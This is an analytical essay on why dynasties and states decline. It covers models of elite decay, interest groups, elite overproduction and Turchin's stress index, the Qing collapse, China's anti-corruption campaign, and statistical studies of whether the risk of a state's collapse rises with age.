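In *The Dynastic Cycle and the Stationary State* (1989), the economist Dan Usher built a model in which a dynasty can collapse without anyone becoming lazy or wicked. People are farmers, bandits or rulers. In Usher's 1986 working paper of the same title, rulers tax farmers and hunt bandits only out of self-interest, and deaths in combat strongly affect how fast the population grows. As the population rises, farmers get poorer and the rulers' surplus per head shrinks. Either poverty stops population growth while the rulers still have a surplus, and society settles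 into a poor but stable despotism, or the surplus runs out first and the rulers become bandits.

An invented example shows how small the difference can be. Suppose that *N* million farmers grow 20√*N* million sacks of grain a year and that each farmer needs 2 sacks to live. Rulers take half of the rest. There is one ruler for every 20 farmers, and rulers turn to robbery if they get fewer than 8 sacks each. With 25 million farmers, each farmer grows 4 sacks and keeps 3, and each ruler gets 20.

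If farmers stop raising larger families once they keep only 2.5 sacks, the population levels off at about 44 million, each ruler gets 10 sacks, and the government survives. If farmers go on having more children until they keep only 2.1 sacks, the population grows toward 83 million, but at 51 million each ruler's income drops to 8 sacks and the government breaks up.

Fighting then reduces the population until the land can support rulers again. The survivors live better than their parents did, but only because fewer people share the land. In Usher's model the new dynasty's rulers are just as selfish as the old ones, although anyone comparing the two periods might credit them with good government.

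In *Famine, Revolt, and the Dynastic Cycle*, Chu and Lee (1994) observed that large falls in China's population often coincided with changes of dynasty. They blamed most of these falls on civil wars, which famine or overcrowding had often set off. They argued that population models that track only people's ages and numbers cannot explain this, so their model also tracks how many people are peasants, bandits and rulers. Their econometric tests support the model.

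The population data are a weak point. *Demographic Impacts of Climatic Fluctuations in Northeast China, 1749-1909* (2024) notes that Chu and Lee and others mostly assumed the population fell because more people died, though families may also have had fewer children. Many historical counts also come from tax registers, and a collapsing government registers fewer people even if nobody dies. This would make dynastic change and population loss coincide more closely in the records than they did in fact.

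The model is also flexible enough to cover places without a cycle. *Generalized models as a universal approach* contrasts China's alternation of order and anarchy with the long stability of European dynasties, and the same three groups can generate either pattern. Testing the model would require first measuring how quickly poverty slowed population growth in each region, then using those measurements to predict which dynasties would collapse.

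*Chinese Dynastic Cycles of Corruption and Power* (Zou 2025) simulates dynasties with the Van der Pol equation, which engineers use to describe circuits that oscillate by themselves. The equation produces cycles regardless of what happened in China, so the simulation cannot show that Chinese dynasties followed a cycle. Zou also uses the equation to explain why the Han and Tang dynasties outlasted the Song, but the Song lasted longer than the Tang, counting the century and a half when it held only the south.

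### Deeper change, weather and invasion

John K. Fairbank, an American historian of China, thought the idea of the dynastic cycle had kept scholars from understanding what drove Chinese history. At most, he accepted it as a superficial political pattern beneath which technology, the economy and society changed. A census in AD 2 counted about 60 million people, and by 1850 there were more than 400 million. Between those dates, officials chosen by examination replaced the old aristocracy, and merchants built a national market that depended on imported silver. Some Ming peasants needed silver to pay their taxes, a problem Han peasants had not faced.

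Governments could decay in similar ways within very different economies, so Fairbank's objection doesn't rule out a cycle. But it does make treating each dynasty's fall as another trial of the same experiment risky. The idea of a cycle also draws attention to emperors and their courts, and away from the centuries in which no dynasty ruled the whole country.

Climate is a rival explanation for the fall of dynasties. Stalagmites record past rainfall in their chemistry, and Pingzhong Zhang and colleagues used one from Wanxiang Cave in northern China to reconstruct 1,810 years of summer monsoons. *Villager's dilemma* (2009) quotes their finding that the monsoon was generally weak in the last decades of the Tang, Yuan and Ming dynasties, and strong in the first decades of the Northern Song. Researchers who compared temperature records with lists of wars found that wars were more frequent in colder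 periods and that most changes of dynasty came in those periods.

If bad weather brought these dynasties down, their fall is poor evidence of bad rule. But weather cannot be the whole cause. A drought in northern China from 1876 to 1879 led to a famine that killed around ten million people, yet the Qing stayed in power for another three decades. Defenders of the material cycle can reply that a drought topples a dynasty only if the granaries are already empty. To check this, historians would need to compare how strong and weak governments coped with equally severe droughts.

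Invasion raises a similar problem. The Jurchen, a people from Manchuria, took northern China from the Song in 1127, and the Mongols had conquered the rest by 1279. The Southern Song were rich and had held the Mongols off for decades, while older powers in Persia, Russia and Iraq fell far more quickly, so their defeat is better evidence of Mongol strength than of Song misrule. The anthropologist Thomas Barfield argued that steppe empires usually flourished alongside strong Chinese dynasties, because they lived on tribute and trade that only a rich China could supply. If so, steppe invaders were not simply waiting for China to weaken.

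### Mao's answer and Xi's

The Chinese Communist Party has treated the cycle as a practical problem. In July 1945 Huang Yanpei, an educator and politician, visited the party's wartime base at Yan'an and asked Mao Zedong how the party would avoid the decay and collapse of earlier rulers. According to Kilpatrick of the China Media Project, Mao replied that the party had found a new path called democracy, and that the government would not slacken as long as the people supervised it.

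Once in power, Mao allowed little supervision. Huang's son, a hydraulic engineer named Huang Wanli, opposed a dam on the Yellow River in 1957, and the party labelled him a rightist the same year. The dam silted up, as he had warned. Between 1959 and 1961 a famine caused largely by Mao's policies killed tens of millions of people, and the regime survived. Its survival is hard to reconcile with any theory in which rulers lose power because of misrule on such a scale.

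Kilpatrick writes that party thinkers considered the question closed until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, because they believed socialist states were exempt from the cycle. Xi Jinping began speaking of "self-revolution" in 2015, and in 2021 he presented it as the second answer to Huang's question, alongside Mao's. In *Break the Cycle of Rise and Fall Through Party Self-Reform* (2025), the official translation of a 2022 speech, Xi compares it to performing surgery on oneself. He calls corruption the greatest threat to state power and wants supervision within the party to take the leading role. He also says that public scrutiny and self-reform are essentially the same, but they differ in who can start or stop an investigation.

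The party has acted on the idea. It has issued or revised more than 80 internal regulations since 2012, according to Beijing Review's *The discipline drive* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, its discipline agencies opened 800,000 cases and punished 680,000 people, including 105 at the level of provincial leader, minister or above, according to Dong and Sun's *前三季度全国纪检监察机关处分68万人* (2026). In October 2026 the Central Committee adopted a resolution on governing the party strictly, which Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) announced. It orders investigators to pursue hidden forms of bribery, such as favours officials collect after retiring, according to Xinhua's *How the CPC plans to sustain its anti-corruption drive* (2026).

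The Taiwanese journalist Huang Xinhui reported in *中共五中全會出席率創歷史最低！* (2026) that only 279 full and alternate members of the Central Committee attended that meeting, down from 315 a year earlier, and that it confirmed the expulsion of 33 senior officials from the party. On 24 November the authorities announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the party chief of Shanghai. The Straits Times' *China investigates Politburo member Chen Jining, state media reports* (2026) counts him as the fourth member of the 24-strong Politburo, the party's top leadership body, to come under investigation since 2025.

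The best evidence that this is correction is that 467,000 of the 680,000 people punished were villagers, company employees and others without official rank, who could hardly have threatened Xi. Punishing a village accountant who steals medical funds helps the village, whatever Xi's motives. But the totals do not show that corruption has fallen, because investigators could be catching a larger share of a shrinking number of offenders or a constant share of a growing number.

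There is more reason to suspect a purge at the top. The discipline commission's plan for 2026, translated in Tracking People's Daily's *What the CCDI Plenary Tells us about China's Anti-Corruption & Discipline Inspection Agenda for 2026*, puts political loyalty first and calls for removing "two-faced people" and factions. Kilpatrick argues that the campaign is really about defending Xi's power. The political scientists Peter Lorentzen and Xi Lu studied the campaign's early years and found that personal ties to Xi seemed to protect officials from investigation, while ties to other top leaders did not.

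That protection has since weakened. Henni (2026), in *Xi : la purge sans fin des cadres «corrompus»*, notes that the purge now reaches people Xi himself promoted. The investigators may have become more impartial, or Xi may have come to distrust his own allies, as Ibn Khaldun thought rulers tended to do. Chen's case could fit either explanation. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *China's purgemeister Xi Jinping strikes again*, write that outsiders don't know why Chen fell. They ask whether Xi is removing possible challengers before the 2027 party congress, where they expect him to take a fourth term.

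A real anti-corruption drive can also be a purge. If most senior officials have taken bribes, a leader can enforce the law and remove his rivals on true charges. To tell whether he is singling out rivals, one would need to know which equally corrupt officials he left alone, and the party does not publish that.

Zhu Yuanzhang, the founder of the Ming, tried something similar. In 1385 he had tens of thousands of people executed over one embezzlement case, by the traditional count. He later executed many of the generals who had helped him win the throne. When his grandson inherited the throne in 1398, few able commanders were left. An uncle rebelled against the grandson the next year and overthrew him in 1402.

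## Why might ruling elites get worse over time?

Ibn Khaldun traced decay to the loss of asabiyya, and Chinese writers traced it to bad emperors or shrinking tax rolls. Modern social scientists have looked for causes that could operate in any country, with or without a ruling family. Some blame rulers for shutting out able people, others blame interest groups outside the government, and others think decay starts when too many people want to join the elite.

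### Elites that stop admitting outsiders

Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian economist and sociologist, thought that a minority rules every society, whatever its constitution, and that every such minority declines. The New Statesman (2017) quotes his remark that "History is the graveyard of elites".

Elites get worse partly because ability does not pass reliably from parents to children. Suppose everyone in a founding elite is able to govern, and a third of able people's children are able too, compared with 5% of everyone else's. If the elite gives its places only to its children, 33% of the second generation is able, 14% of the third and 9% of the fourth. By then nearly all the able people in the country are outside the elite.

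An elite can avoid getting worse by letting able outsiders rise and incapable insiders sink, which Pareto called the circulation of elites. He compared a healthy ruling class to a slowly flowing river and a revolution to a flood. If circulation is blocked, incapable people collect at the top and capable ones at the bottom, until a revolution replaces one elite with another. Pareto also thought elites lose the will to use force. Governments that survive by bargaining promote people who are good at bargaining, and these people may hesitate when a tougher group attacks.

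The theory predicts that closed elites fall sooner than open ones, but the Venetian republic lasted another 500 years after it largely restricted its Great Council, which chose its officials, to families that already sat there in 1297. In 1381, after a war with Genoa, it admitted thirty new families, and in the seventeenth century it sold seats to many more. A follower of Pareto could say that these new families kept the republic going, although buying a seat is better evidence of wealth than of talent.

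Nearly every elite tries to pass on its position through nepotism and expensive schooling, so signs of a closed elite are easy to find anywhere. Jacobin's *Vilfredo Pareto’s Sociology of a Ruling Class in Decline* (2026) calls the present-day United States a disturbingly neat fit for Pareto's model, but a fair test of that claim requires a measure of how closed the elite is, such as the share of senior officials whose fathers held office.

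### Rulers who prefer mediocre advisers

Pareto's account doesn't explain why rulers shut out able people if this is so dangerous. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin suggested that able advisers are dangerous too, because they are better at judging when a plot will succeed.

Suppose that plotters ask a ruler's chief minister to join them. If they win, he gets a reward worth 10 to him. If they lose, the ruler kills him, which he counts as a loss of 20. Staying loyal is worth 2. A quarter of plots are strong and succeed 90% of the time, and the rest succeed 10% of the time. A dull minister cannot tell them apart, so he gives every plot the average chance of 30%. Joining is then worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11 to him, and he always stays loyal. An able minister is no less honest, but he can recognise a strong plot. Joining one is worth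 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 to him, so he betrays the ruler in one plot out of four.

The ruler has to weigh this risk against the benefits of good administration. A ruler who faces few plots can appoint able ministers, but a weak one may be safer with mediocre ones. Gehlbach, a political scientist, calls this the first model of the choice between loyalty and competence in autocracies. He and two colleagues are working on a version in which the minister can try to seize power for himself. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a co-author of the original paper describes it as a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is poorly suited to precise forecasts.

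Some evidence supports the basic idea. The political scientist Daniel Mattingly studied more than 10,000 appointments in the Chinese army. He found that leaders who felt threatened at home favoured officers with personal ties to them, but put more weight on competence when the threat came from abroad. The theory may also help explain why Zhu Yuanzhang, the first Ming emperor, killed so many of his generals. He executed one of the best, Lan Yu, in 1393, the year after the emperor's adult heir died and left a teenage grandson next in line.

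On its own, though, the model does not explain why rule would get worse as a regime ages. If a regime becomes more secure over time, its rulers should appoint better people. Rule would get worse only if rulers became more vulnerable, perhaps because they are old and have no obvious successor. The decline could then reinforce itself, since bad advisers lose wars and revenue, which makes the ruler weaker and more afraid of good advisers.

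### Ministers who fear for their seats

In *Political Selection and Persistence of Bad Governments* (2010), Daron Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin showed that an incompetent government can last indefinitely even if most citizens want a better one and only one minister has to agree to the change.

Suppose a government has three seats and six politicians could fill them. Their competence scores run from 6 for A down to 1 for F, and a government's competence is the sum of its members' scores. The worst possible government, DEF, is in office with a score of 6, while the best, ABC, would score 15. To change the government, a majority of citizens and at least one current minister must agree.

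D could offer to stay on and bring in A and B. The new government, ABD, would score 14. But A and B would then agree to replace D with C, which raises the score to 15 and lets both of them keep their seats. D can foresee this, so if D values office more than good government, D won't make the offer. E and F won't make a similar offer, for the same reason. Any government other than DEF must include A, B or C, and whichever of them gets in will agree to ABC, so DEF stays in power.

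If ministers had no veto, the citizens would install ABC. When ministers do have a veto, giving them more power to block changes can help. Suppose two ministers have to agree to any change. D and E can now safely replace F with A, because A cannot remove either of them without the other's consent, and neither will give it. The result is ADE, which scores 11. A minister with complete job security helps even more. If D is a king whom nobody can remove, he can appoint A and B without risk, which raises the score to 14. Acemoglu and his colleagues conclude that royal dictatorships may govern better than juntas, because the people with a veto in a royal dictatorship are less afraid of change.

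The example works only if the politicians cannot make binding promises. If A and B could guarantee D a seat for life, D would let them in. The example also leaves out revolts, so it shows only that ordinary politics will not necessarily remove a bad government.

The ministers in the example are just as incompetent at the start as at the end. Government gets worse over time only when circumstances change. Ministers who were good at winning a war may be poor at running the country afterwards, and by then they can block their replacements. In the full model, more democratic institutions make it more likely that a competent government comes to power after such a change.

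### Interest groups that accumulate

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that stable societies slowly accumulate groups outside government that protect their members' incomes at other people's expense. These include professional associations, trade unions, farm lobbies and firms that fix prices.

These groups take a long time to form. Olson explained why in *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed*, a summary of the book in *Resources*. A tariff helps every firm in an industry, including those that gave nothing to the campaign for it, so each firm would rather let the others pay. A large group can therefore organise only if it finds a way to reward people who join or punish those who don't, which takes able leaders and some luck. Olson's favourite example was Jimmy Hoffa, the future union boss, who organised warehouse workers on a hot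 day when a load of ripe strawberries needed moving at once. Once a group exists, it rarely closes down, because its officers want to keep their jobs.

Small groups also have little reason to care about the damage they do. Suppose that a lobby's members earn 1% of national income, and that a tariff would bring them $10 million while costing the country $500 million in lost output. Their share of the loss is $5 million, so they still gain $5 million overall. A federation whose members earn half of national income would bear $250 million of the loss, so it would not lobby for the tariff. Olson called such large groups "encompassing" and thought they did much less harm.

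Olson used this theory to explain why West Germany and Japan grew so fast after the Second World War while Britain lagged behind. Dictatorship and Allied occupation had destroyed many of the old interest groups in the defeated countries, and some of the new ones were encompassing. Britain had gone longer without invasion or revolution, so it had more old groups. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Olson expected fast growth after an upheaval only once "a free and stable legal order is established". He also thought countries could grow fast without an upheaval, since opening a country to trade weakens groups that depend on protection from outside competitors.

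The German case has not held up well. Eichengreen and Ritschl (2008), in *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s*, found little sign that the war had removed Germany's interest groups. Collective bargaining soon returned, along with workers' legal say in how firms were run, and much of the regulation of the 1930s survived for decades. They attribute most of the growth to recovery. From mid-1944, Allied bombers concentrated on railways, power and fuel, which halted factories without destroying most of them. In 1948, West German industrial capacity was 13% higher than in 1936, but total output was only 64% of its 1938 level. With so much unused capacity, the economy could grow quickly once supplies returned. *West German Growth and Institutions, 1945-90* finds that investment and catching up with richer countries explain growth well from 1960 to 1973 but cannot fully explain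 it in the 1950s. This would fit postwar recovery at least as well as a lasting benefit from the loss of interest groups.

Statistical tests that use many countries or US states are more favorable to Olson. In *Explaining the Rain*, Heckelman (2007) reviewed more than 50 works and judged the theory "generally but certainly not universally supported". Many of those works followed Olson's own test on US states, which used a state's age as a stand-in for a count of its interest groups and measured the age of the defeated southern states from the end of the Civil War. As Heckelman reports, Olson found that older states had more union members and slower growth. But the southern states were also poorer, and poor economies often grow faster because they can copy richer ones. In *Macroeconomic, Political and Institutional Factors of Economic Growth*, Zhorayev and He (2022) tested the theory on recent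 decades and found that a country's initial income was the most reliable predictor of its growth.

Counting the groups directly is more convincing. *Special-Interest Groups and Growth* (Wilson, Coates and Heckelman, 2007) did this for 86 countries and found that those with more groups grew more slowly. The pattern may vary between countries. An earlier study of 42 countries, *Interest Groups and Investment* (Coates and Heckelman, 2003), found that interest groups reduced investment in the rich countries of the OECD but had a different effect elsewhere. Causation could also run the other way. *Institutions and Economic Growth* (Booth, Melling and Dartmann, 1997) compared postwar West Germany, Sweden and Britain and argued that changes in markets and politics can shape a country's institutions. *Special Interest Groups and Growth* (Hager, 2020) combined many earlier tests and suggested that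 the theory is too complex for standard statistical methods to settle.

Even if Olson was right about growth, his theory does not imply that stagnation brings down regimes. Britain grew slowly for decades without a revolution.

### Too many people competing for power

The sociologist Jack Goldstone offered a theory of why regimes break down in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), which Turchin developed further. In this theory, when a population grows faster than its farmland and output, ordinary people get poorer. Some landowners and merchants get richer, because labour is cheap and land is scarce, and they educate their sons for government posts. But the number of posts hardly grows. This elite overproduction leaves many educated, ambitious people with a grievance. Meanwhile, the state has more people to govern and more soldiers to pay, and its revenue cannot keep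 up.

Pareto and Turchin both expect frustrated outsiders to lead revolts. Pareto would advise a ruler to let the ablest of them into the elite. In Turchin's view this is not enough, because replacing one official with another leaves just as many people without a post.

Turchin combines the three pressures in a political stress index (PSI):

PSI = MMP × EMP × SFD

Mass mobilisation potential (MMP) is how ready ordinary people are to join a revolt. Researchers usually estimate it from low wages or a shortage of land, and some add the share of people who are young or live in towns. Elite mobilisation potential (EMP) is how ready elites and would-be elites are to fight each other or the government, and it rises with the number of candidates for each post. State fiscal distress (SFD) is how short of money the state is. Researchers estimate it from the state's debt or deficit, and sometimes include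 people's distrust of the government.

For example, a kingdom might have 10 million peasants, 2,000 candidates for 200 posts, and a debt equal to half a year's revenue. If all three factors start at 1, the index is also 1. A century later, 16 million peasants share the same land, 4,000 candidates want the same 200 posts, and the debt is three-quarters of a year's revenue. MMP is now 1.6, EMP is 2 and SFD is 1.5, so the index is 4.8. The king could create 200 more posts, which would return EMP to 1 and lower the index to 2.4. But if the new salaries raise the debt to a full year's revenue, SFD rises to 2 and the index is 3.2.

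Multiplying the factors reflects the idea that each pressure makes the others more dangerous. Hungry peasants seldom organise a war without educated leaders, and a solvent government can usually feed or defeat them. But multiplication also gives a state with no debt a score of zero, however angry its people are, which is hard to believe.

### The Qing, 1644–1912

In *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* (2023), Orlandi, Hoyer, Turchin and colleagues calculated the index for every decade from 1640 to 1910. They measured MMP by people per unit of farmland, EMP by people per top examination degree, and SFD by the government's deficit as a share of revenue.

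All three got much worse. Farmland per person fell by about two-fifths between 1766 and 1812. In 1691, about 6% of the 2,500 candidates passed the metropolitan examination, the last big hurdle before the top degree. By 1850, only 3.5% of 6,000 candidates passed. The government also sold more than 315,000 lesser degrees between 1820 and 1850 to raise money, which created still more degree holders without posts. Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping rebellion, had failed the examinations four times, and his cousin, another of its leaders, had failed five times.

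The team then counted the years of internal war in each decade. The index alone accounted for about half of the variation in these counts, and the index from one decade earlier predicted them even better. Droughts, famines and foreign wars had no significant relationship with internal war once the team controlled for the index.

This is better evidence than a story about one revolt, but it has serious weaknesses. The study has only 28 data points, and the team filled gaps in the records by fitting smooth curves. Such curves can use later figures to estimate earlier ones, which makes it harder to know whether the pressure came first. Rebellion also contributed to the money problems, since the Qing spent more than 290 million ounces of silver defeating the Taiping. The team partly allowed for this by including the previous decade's wars in one of its tests.

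The study also provides little evidence about whether elite overproduction mattered separately from overcrowding. Its elite measure divides China's whole population by the number of top degrees, because the team had no yearly figures for candidates. Farmland and top degrees changed far less than the population did, so MMP and EMP mostly rise and fall together. If the population doubles while farmland and top degrees stay fixed, the index quadruples, even if no more people try to join the elite.

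It also does not fully explain the end of the dynasty. The index peaked in the 1840s, shortly before the great rebellions, but the Qing did not fall until 1912, after the population had declined and the government had created more posts. Orlandi and colleagues reply that the pressure never returned to its early level, and that foreign powers added a challenge the weakened state could not meet.

### Bennett's simulated empires

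Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, tested a related theory by simulating Europe, Asia and North Africa from 1500 BC to AD 1500, divided into regions of roughly 25,000 square kilometres. Farmers in each state support a small class of warriors, who defend its land and try to seize more. A state can annex a region if it can send 20% more warriors there than the defender can. Conquest makes room for more warriors, but every state eventually runs into strong neighbours or land too far away to supply, while its warriors keep having children. Once the warriors in any one region reach 85% of the number it can support, a civil war starts and the state splits in two.

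Across 32 runs, about 30% of states ended in this kind of collapse, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires all collapsed from within, because no neighbour was strong enough to conquer them. The first states to settle empty land could last around 500 years before collapsing, but states that emerged from a collapse lasted only about 200 years, because they started with many warriors. If this is right, a collapse brings less relief than one might hope.

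The simulation reproduces about 73% of the variation in where large states stood over the 3,000 years. It does worse on Europe and India after AD 500, where it produces a few huge empires like China's instead of many competing kingdoms. Bennett also left out nomads who conquer and rule farming states, the case that interested Ibn Khaldun.

The 30% comes from a simulation, not a count of real states. Bennett wrote the collapse rule into the program and chose several of its numbers to match history, so, as with Turchin's simulation of asabiyya, the result shows only what could have happened. The simulated states are all equally competent, and they break up because of crowding, not because their rulers get worse.

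### Objections to Turchin

Many historians doubt that anyone can measure the past well enough to find such patterns. Daniel Szechi, a historian of early modern Britain, told *Nature* in 2012 that historians were too ignorant to identify meaningful cycles. But Turchin had already argued in the same journal in 2008 that historians had proposed more than 200 explanations for the fall of Rome and would never narrow the list unless they tested theories against data.

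The quality of that data is a fair concern. Turchin helped found Seshat, a databank that turns expert knowledge about past societies into numbers. In 2021 he and his coauthors retracted a prominent paper based on it, about religion and the growth of complex societies. Critics had shown that the paper treated missing evidence of moralising gods as evidence that a society had none. The team reanalysed the data and stood by its main conclusion. The theory of elite overproduction does not rest on that paper, but anyone who studies the theory has to fill similar gaps in the evidence. In the Qing study, the dates given for some farmland figures differ by decades between the main text and a table.

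Critics can also object that researchers choose new measures for each country, which lets them pick the ones that fit the theory. For the Qing, Orlandi and colleagues used farmland and examination degrees. For the United States, Turchin used wages and the number of lawyers, among other things. He can reply that the same pressure takes different forms in different economies, and Orlandi and colleagues found that using wages instead of farmland made little difference to their results.

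The theory is vaguer about what happens once the pressure is high. It allows for reform, revolution, plague or conquest, so it can predict trouble without predicting that a regime will fall. Russia had poor peasants and a surplus of frustrated nobles in the 1850s, but the tsar's reforms helped it avoid a civil war like China's. *Navigating polycrisis*, which draws on a database of past crises, argues that pressure makes a society more vulnerable to shocks such as drought, but says researchers are still working out how strong the effect is.

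In 2010 Turchin publicly predicted that instability in the United States and western Europe would grow over the following decade and peak around 2020. In 2020 he and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast against counts of riots and anti-government demonstrations, and found that both had risen sharply in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries. The forecast got the direction right at a time when few others expected such a rise. But unrest grew in all these countries at about the same time, after a global financial crisis and as smartphones spread, so the cause may have had little to do with the number of people seeking elite positions in each country. One success also doesn't show how often the method gives false alarms. To measure that, Turchin would have to publish forecasts for many countries, including some that he expects to stay calm.

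## Do states become more fragile as they age?

In *Do civilizations age*, a talk at Oxford, Anders Sandberg notes that explanations of why civilisations end usually imply a growing risk, whether they blame environmental damage, complexity or moral decay. Researchers can therefore test many of these explanations together, without judging how well anyone governed, by checking whether the hazard rate (a surviving state's yearly chance of ending) rises with age. They need only the dates when states began and ended.

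A state's risk of collapse could also stay constant or fall with age. *Theories and Models*, a review of research on collapse, describes the writer Nassim Taleb's idea that the longer a human project has lasted, the more years it is likely to have left.

### Evidence for a constant hazard

In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600, using dates from the political scientist Rein Taagepera's research on how empires grew and shrank. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints the list and gives the average lifespan as 220 years. The lifespans roughly follow an exponential distribution, which is the pattern produced when the risk of collapse stays constant with age. On this evidence, an empire that had stood for 200 years was no more likely to fall in the next year than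 one that had stood for 20.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. He defined an empire as any ruling polity that controlled at least one other. The mean lifespan was 298 years, the median was 210, and the standard deviation was 310. If an empire's risk of ending did not change with age, the same mean would give a median of 207 years and a standard deviation of 298.

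With a constant hazard and a mean life of 298 years, the share of empires that last at least *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*t*/298)

With a constant yearly hazard of 1/298, or roughly 0.34%, an empire's chance of lasting 100 years is e^(−0.336), or about 71%. About 37% of empires last past 300 years and 3.5% past 1,000.

Taagepera observed that few states have lasted a thousand years, and the formula predicts that about six in 168 would. Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires all lasted longer than that: the Pandyan dynasty in southern India, Elam in what is now Iran, the Roman and Byzantine empires, and the republic of Venice. The Pandyan dynasty and Elam fit the formula less well, because Ciliberti dates each at around 2,000 years, and the formula predicts that only about one empire in 800 would last that long.

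Ciliberti also used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between this curve and the share of empires that survived to each age. His p-value of 0.71 means that if the hazard were constant, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 71% of the time. This figure is too high because the standard calculation assumes that the researcher chose the curve before seeing the data. Ciliberti took the mean of 298 years from the same 168 empires, which pulls the curve towards them and shrinks the gap. He could correct for this by simulating thousands of sets of 168 lifespans with a constant hazard, fitting a new mean to each set, and counting how often the gap was at least as large as the real one. The corrected figure would probably be nearer 0.5, so his data would still be compatible with a constant hazard.

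They would also be compatible with some kinds of ageing. Suppose that the hazard doubles over a state's first two centuries, from 0.25% to 0.5% a year, and then stays level. States would last about 241 years on average, and 73% would reach the age of 100, compared with 66% under a constant hazard with the same average life. That gap of 7 percentage points is the largest between the two survival curves. Ciliberti's test rejects a constant hazard only if the gap exceeds about 10 points, so it could easily miss a doubling of the risk. With only 41 empires, the threshold would be about 21 points.

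A constant hazard also seems to predict too many early endings. In *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, Harper fitted a constant hazard of 0.35% a year to 87 civilisations from a list that Luke Kemp published in 2019. The curve matches the later losses well, but it starts from 107 civilisations, 20 more than the list contains, which suggests a shortage of early endings. Arbesman's list of 41 empires has a similar shortage. Under a constant hazard with a mean life of 220 years, about eight of them should have ended within 50 years, but only two did.

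### Are new states safer, or do historians miss the ones that die young?

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) concluded in *The vulnerability of aging states* that new states are safer than older ones. They studied 324 states from Kemp's MOROS dataset that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death. The simplest version is to count how many states reached a given age and how many of those ended soon afterwards. If 200 states reach the age of 100 and 10 of them end in the next ten years, the hazard at that age is about 0.5% a year.

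Scheffer and colleagues found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes their conclusion that new states appear to have "some benefit of youth". This only partly resembles human ageing. A person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, as Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* points out, so few people live past 100. Because the risk to states stops rising, a few can last much longer than the rest.

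The team got a similar result from 291 polities in Seshat, the databank that Turchin helped found. This is weaker confirmation than an independent dataset would give, because Kemp used Seshat as one of his main sources when he compiled MOROS, so both datasets could easily share the same errors.

Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, suggests that young states may look safer than they were because many that died young never entered the datasets. A kingdom that collapses within a few years leaves little for archaeologists to find, and historians may remember it as a revolt. Researchers also sampled most of the Seshat database at 100-year intervals, so a state that lasted 40 years had only about a 40% chance of existing on a sampling date.

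Wand assumed that the true hazard is constant, and multiplied the resulting distribution of lifespans by the chance that a state gets into the dataset at all:

*f*(*t*) ∝ e^(−*λt*)(1 − e^(−*μt*))

Here *λ* is the hazard and *μ* sets how quickly a state's chance of being recorded rises with its lifespan. If *μ* is 0.01, a state that lasted 20 years has an 18% chance of appearing in the dataset, while one that lasted 300 years has a 95% chance. Wand compared this model with the rising-hazard model by AIC, a score that improves with closer fit and worsens with extra parameters. Their scores differed by about 1.1 points on MOROS, too little to favour either. The rising-hazard model scored somewhat better on Seshat.

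One of Kemp's criteria could add to the shortage. To count as a state in MOROS, a polity needs institutions that can function without relying on a ruler's charisma. That definition is reasonable, but it tends to leave out conquests that fell apart when the conqueror died, and including them would raise the hazard in the early years.

Chinese records offer a rough check, because Chinese historians wrote about even very brief dynasties. *Collective Weibull behavior of social atoms* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2012) lists 31 dynasties between 221 BC and 1911, which lasted about 98 years on average. Fourteen lasted less than 50 years, compared with the roughly twelve expected if the risk of falling were the same at every age. So the shortage of short-lived states does not appear in the Chinese records.

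Chen and colleagues also fitted a Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter is 1 if the hazard is constant and above 1 if the hazard rises with age. They got 0.999 for China and 1.42 for 28 Egyptian dynasties. The Egyptian figure would make a dynasty's hazard at age 200 about 1.8 times its hazard at age 50. Both estimates are rough because there are so few dynasties, and the Chinese one could easily be off by a quarter in either direction.

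Defenders of Scheffer and colleagues can reply that many of the short Chinese dynasties were not new states. Between 907 and 960, five dynasties ruled northern China one after another, mostly because generals seized the throne. New regimes might be fragile even if new states are not. *Cliophysics*, a study of modern countries, found that in some of them the risk of political change was high when a polity was new, then fell, and later rose again. Kemp writes in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the ageing pattern remained when the team excluded dynasties. This answers the concern about changes of ruling house, but the data still omit states that nobody recorded.

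### What counts as an ending?

The studies also give different dates for the end of the same empire. The Byzantine empire lasted 350 years according to Arbesman's list and more than a thousand according to Ciliberti's database. Kemp notes that one could date its end to the loss of much of its territory to the Islamic caliphates in the seventh century, the crusaders' sack of Constantinople in 1204, or the Ottoman conquest of the city in 1453. Elam lasted 1,000 years according to Arbesman's list and about 2,000 according to Ciliberti's database. Kemp left Elam and Venice out of MOROS because he excluded polities with doubtful dates or doubtful claims to be states. Removing two of the longest-lived cases makes it harder to see how the hazard changes at great ages.

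Scheffer and colleagues ran their analysis with both early and late estimates of each state's dates. This helps more when historians disagree by a few decades than when they disagree about what kind of event ends a state.

Ciliberti's database treats the Roman empire as one long entity but counts every Chinese dynasty separately. Rome changed ruling families too. After Nero killed himself in AD 68, four men fought over the throne, and the winner, Vespasian, founded a new ruling house, which the Chinese convention would count as a new dynasty. Treating both cases the same way would either split an empire of more than a thousand years into many short ones or merge many short Chinese dynasties into a few long-lived states. Ciliberti says this choice should not matter much because his results are robust, but he does not report a test that recodes either case.

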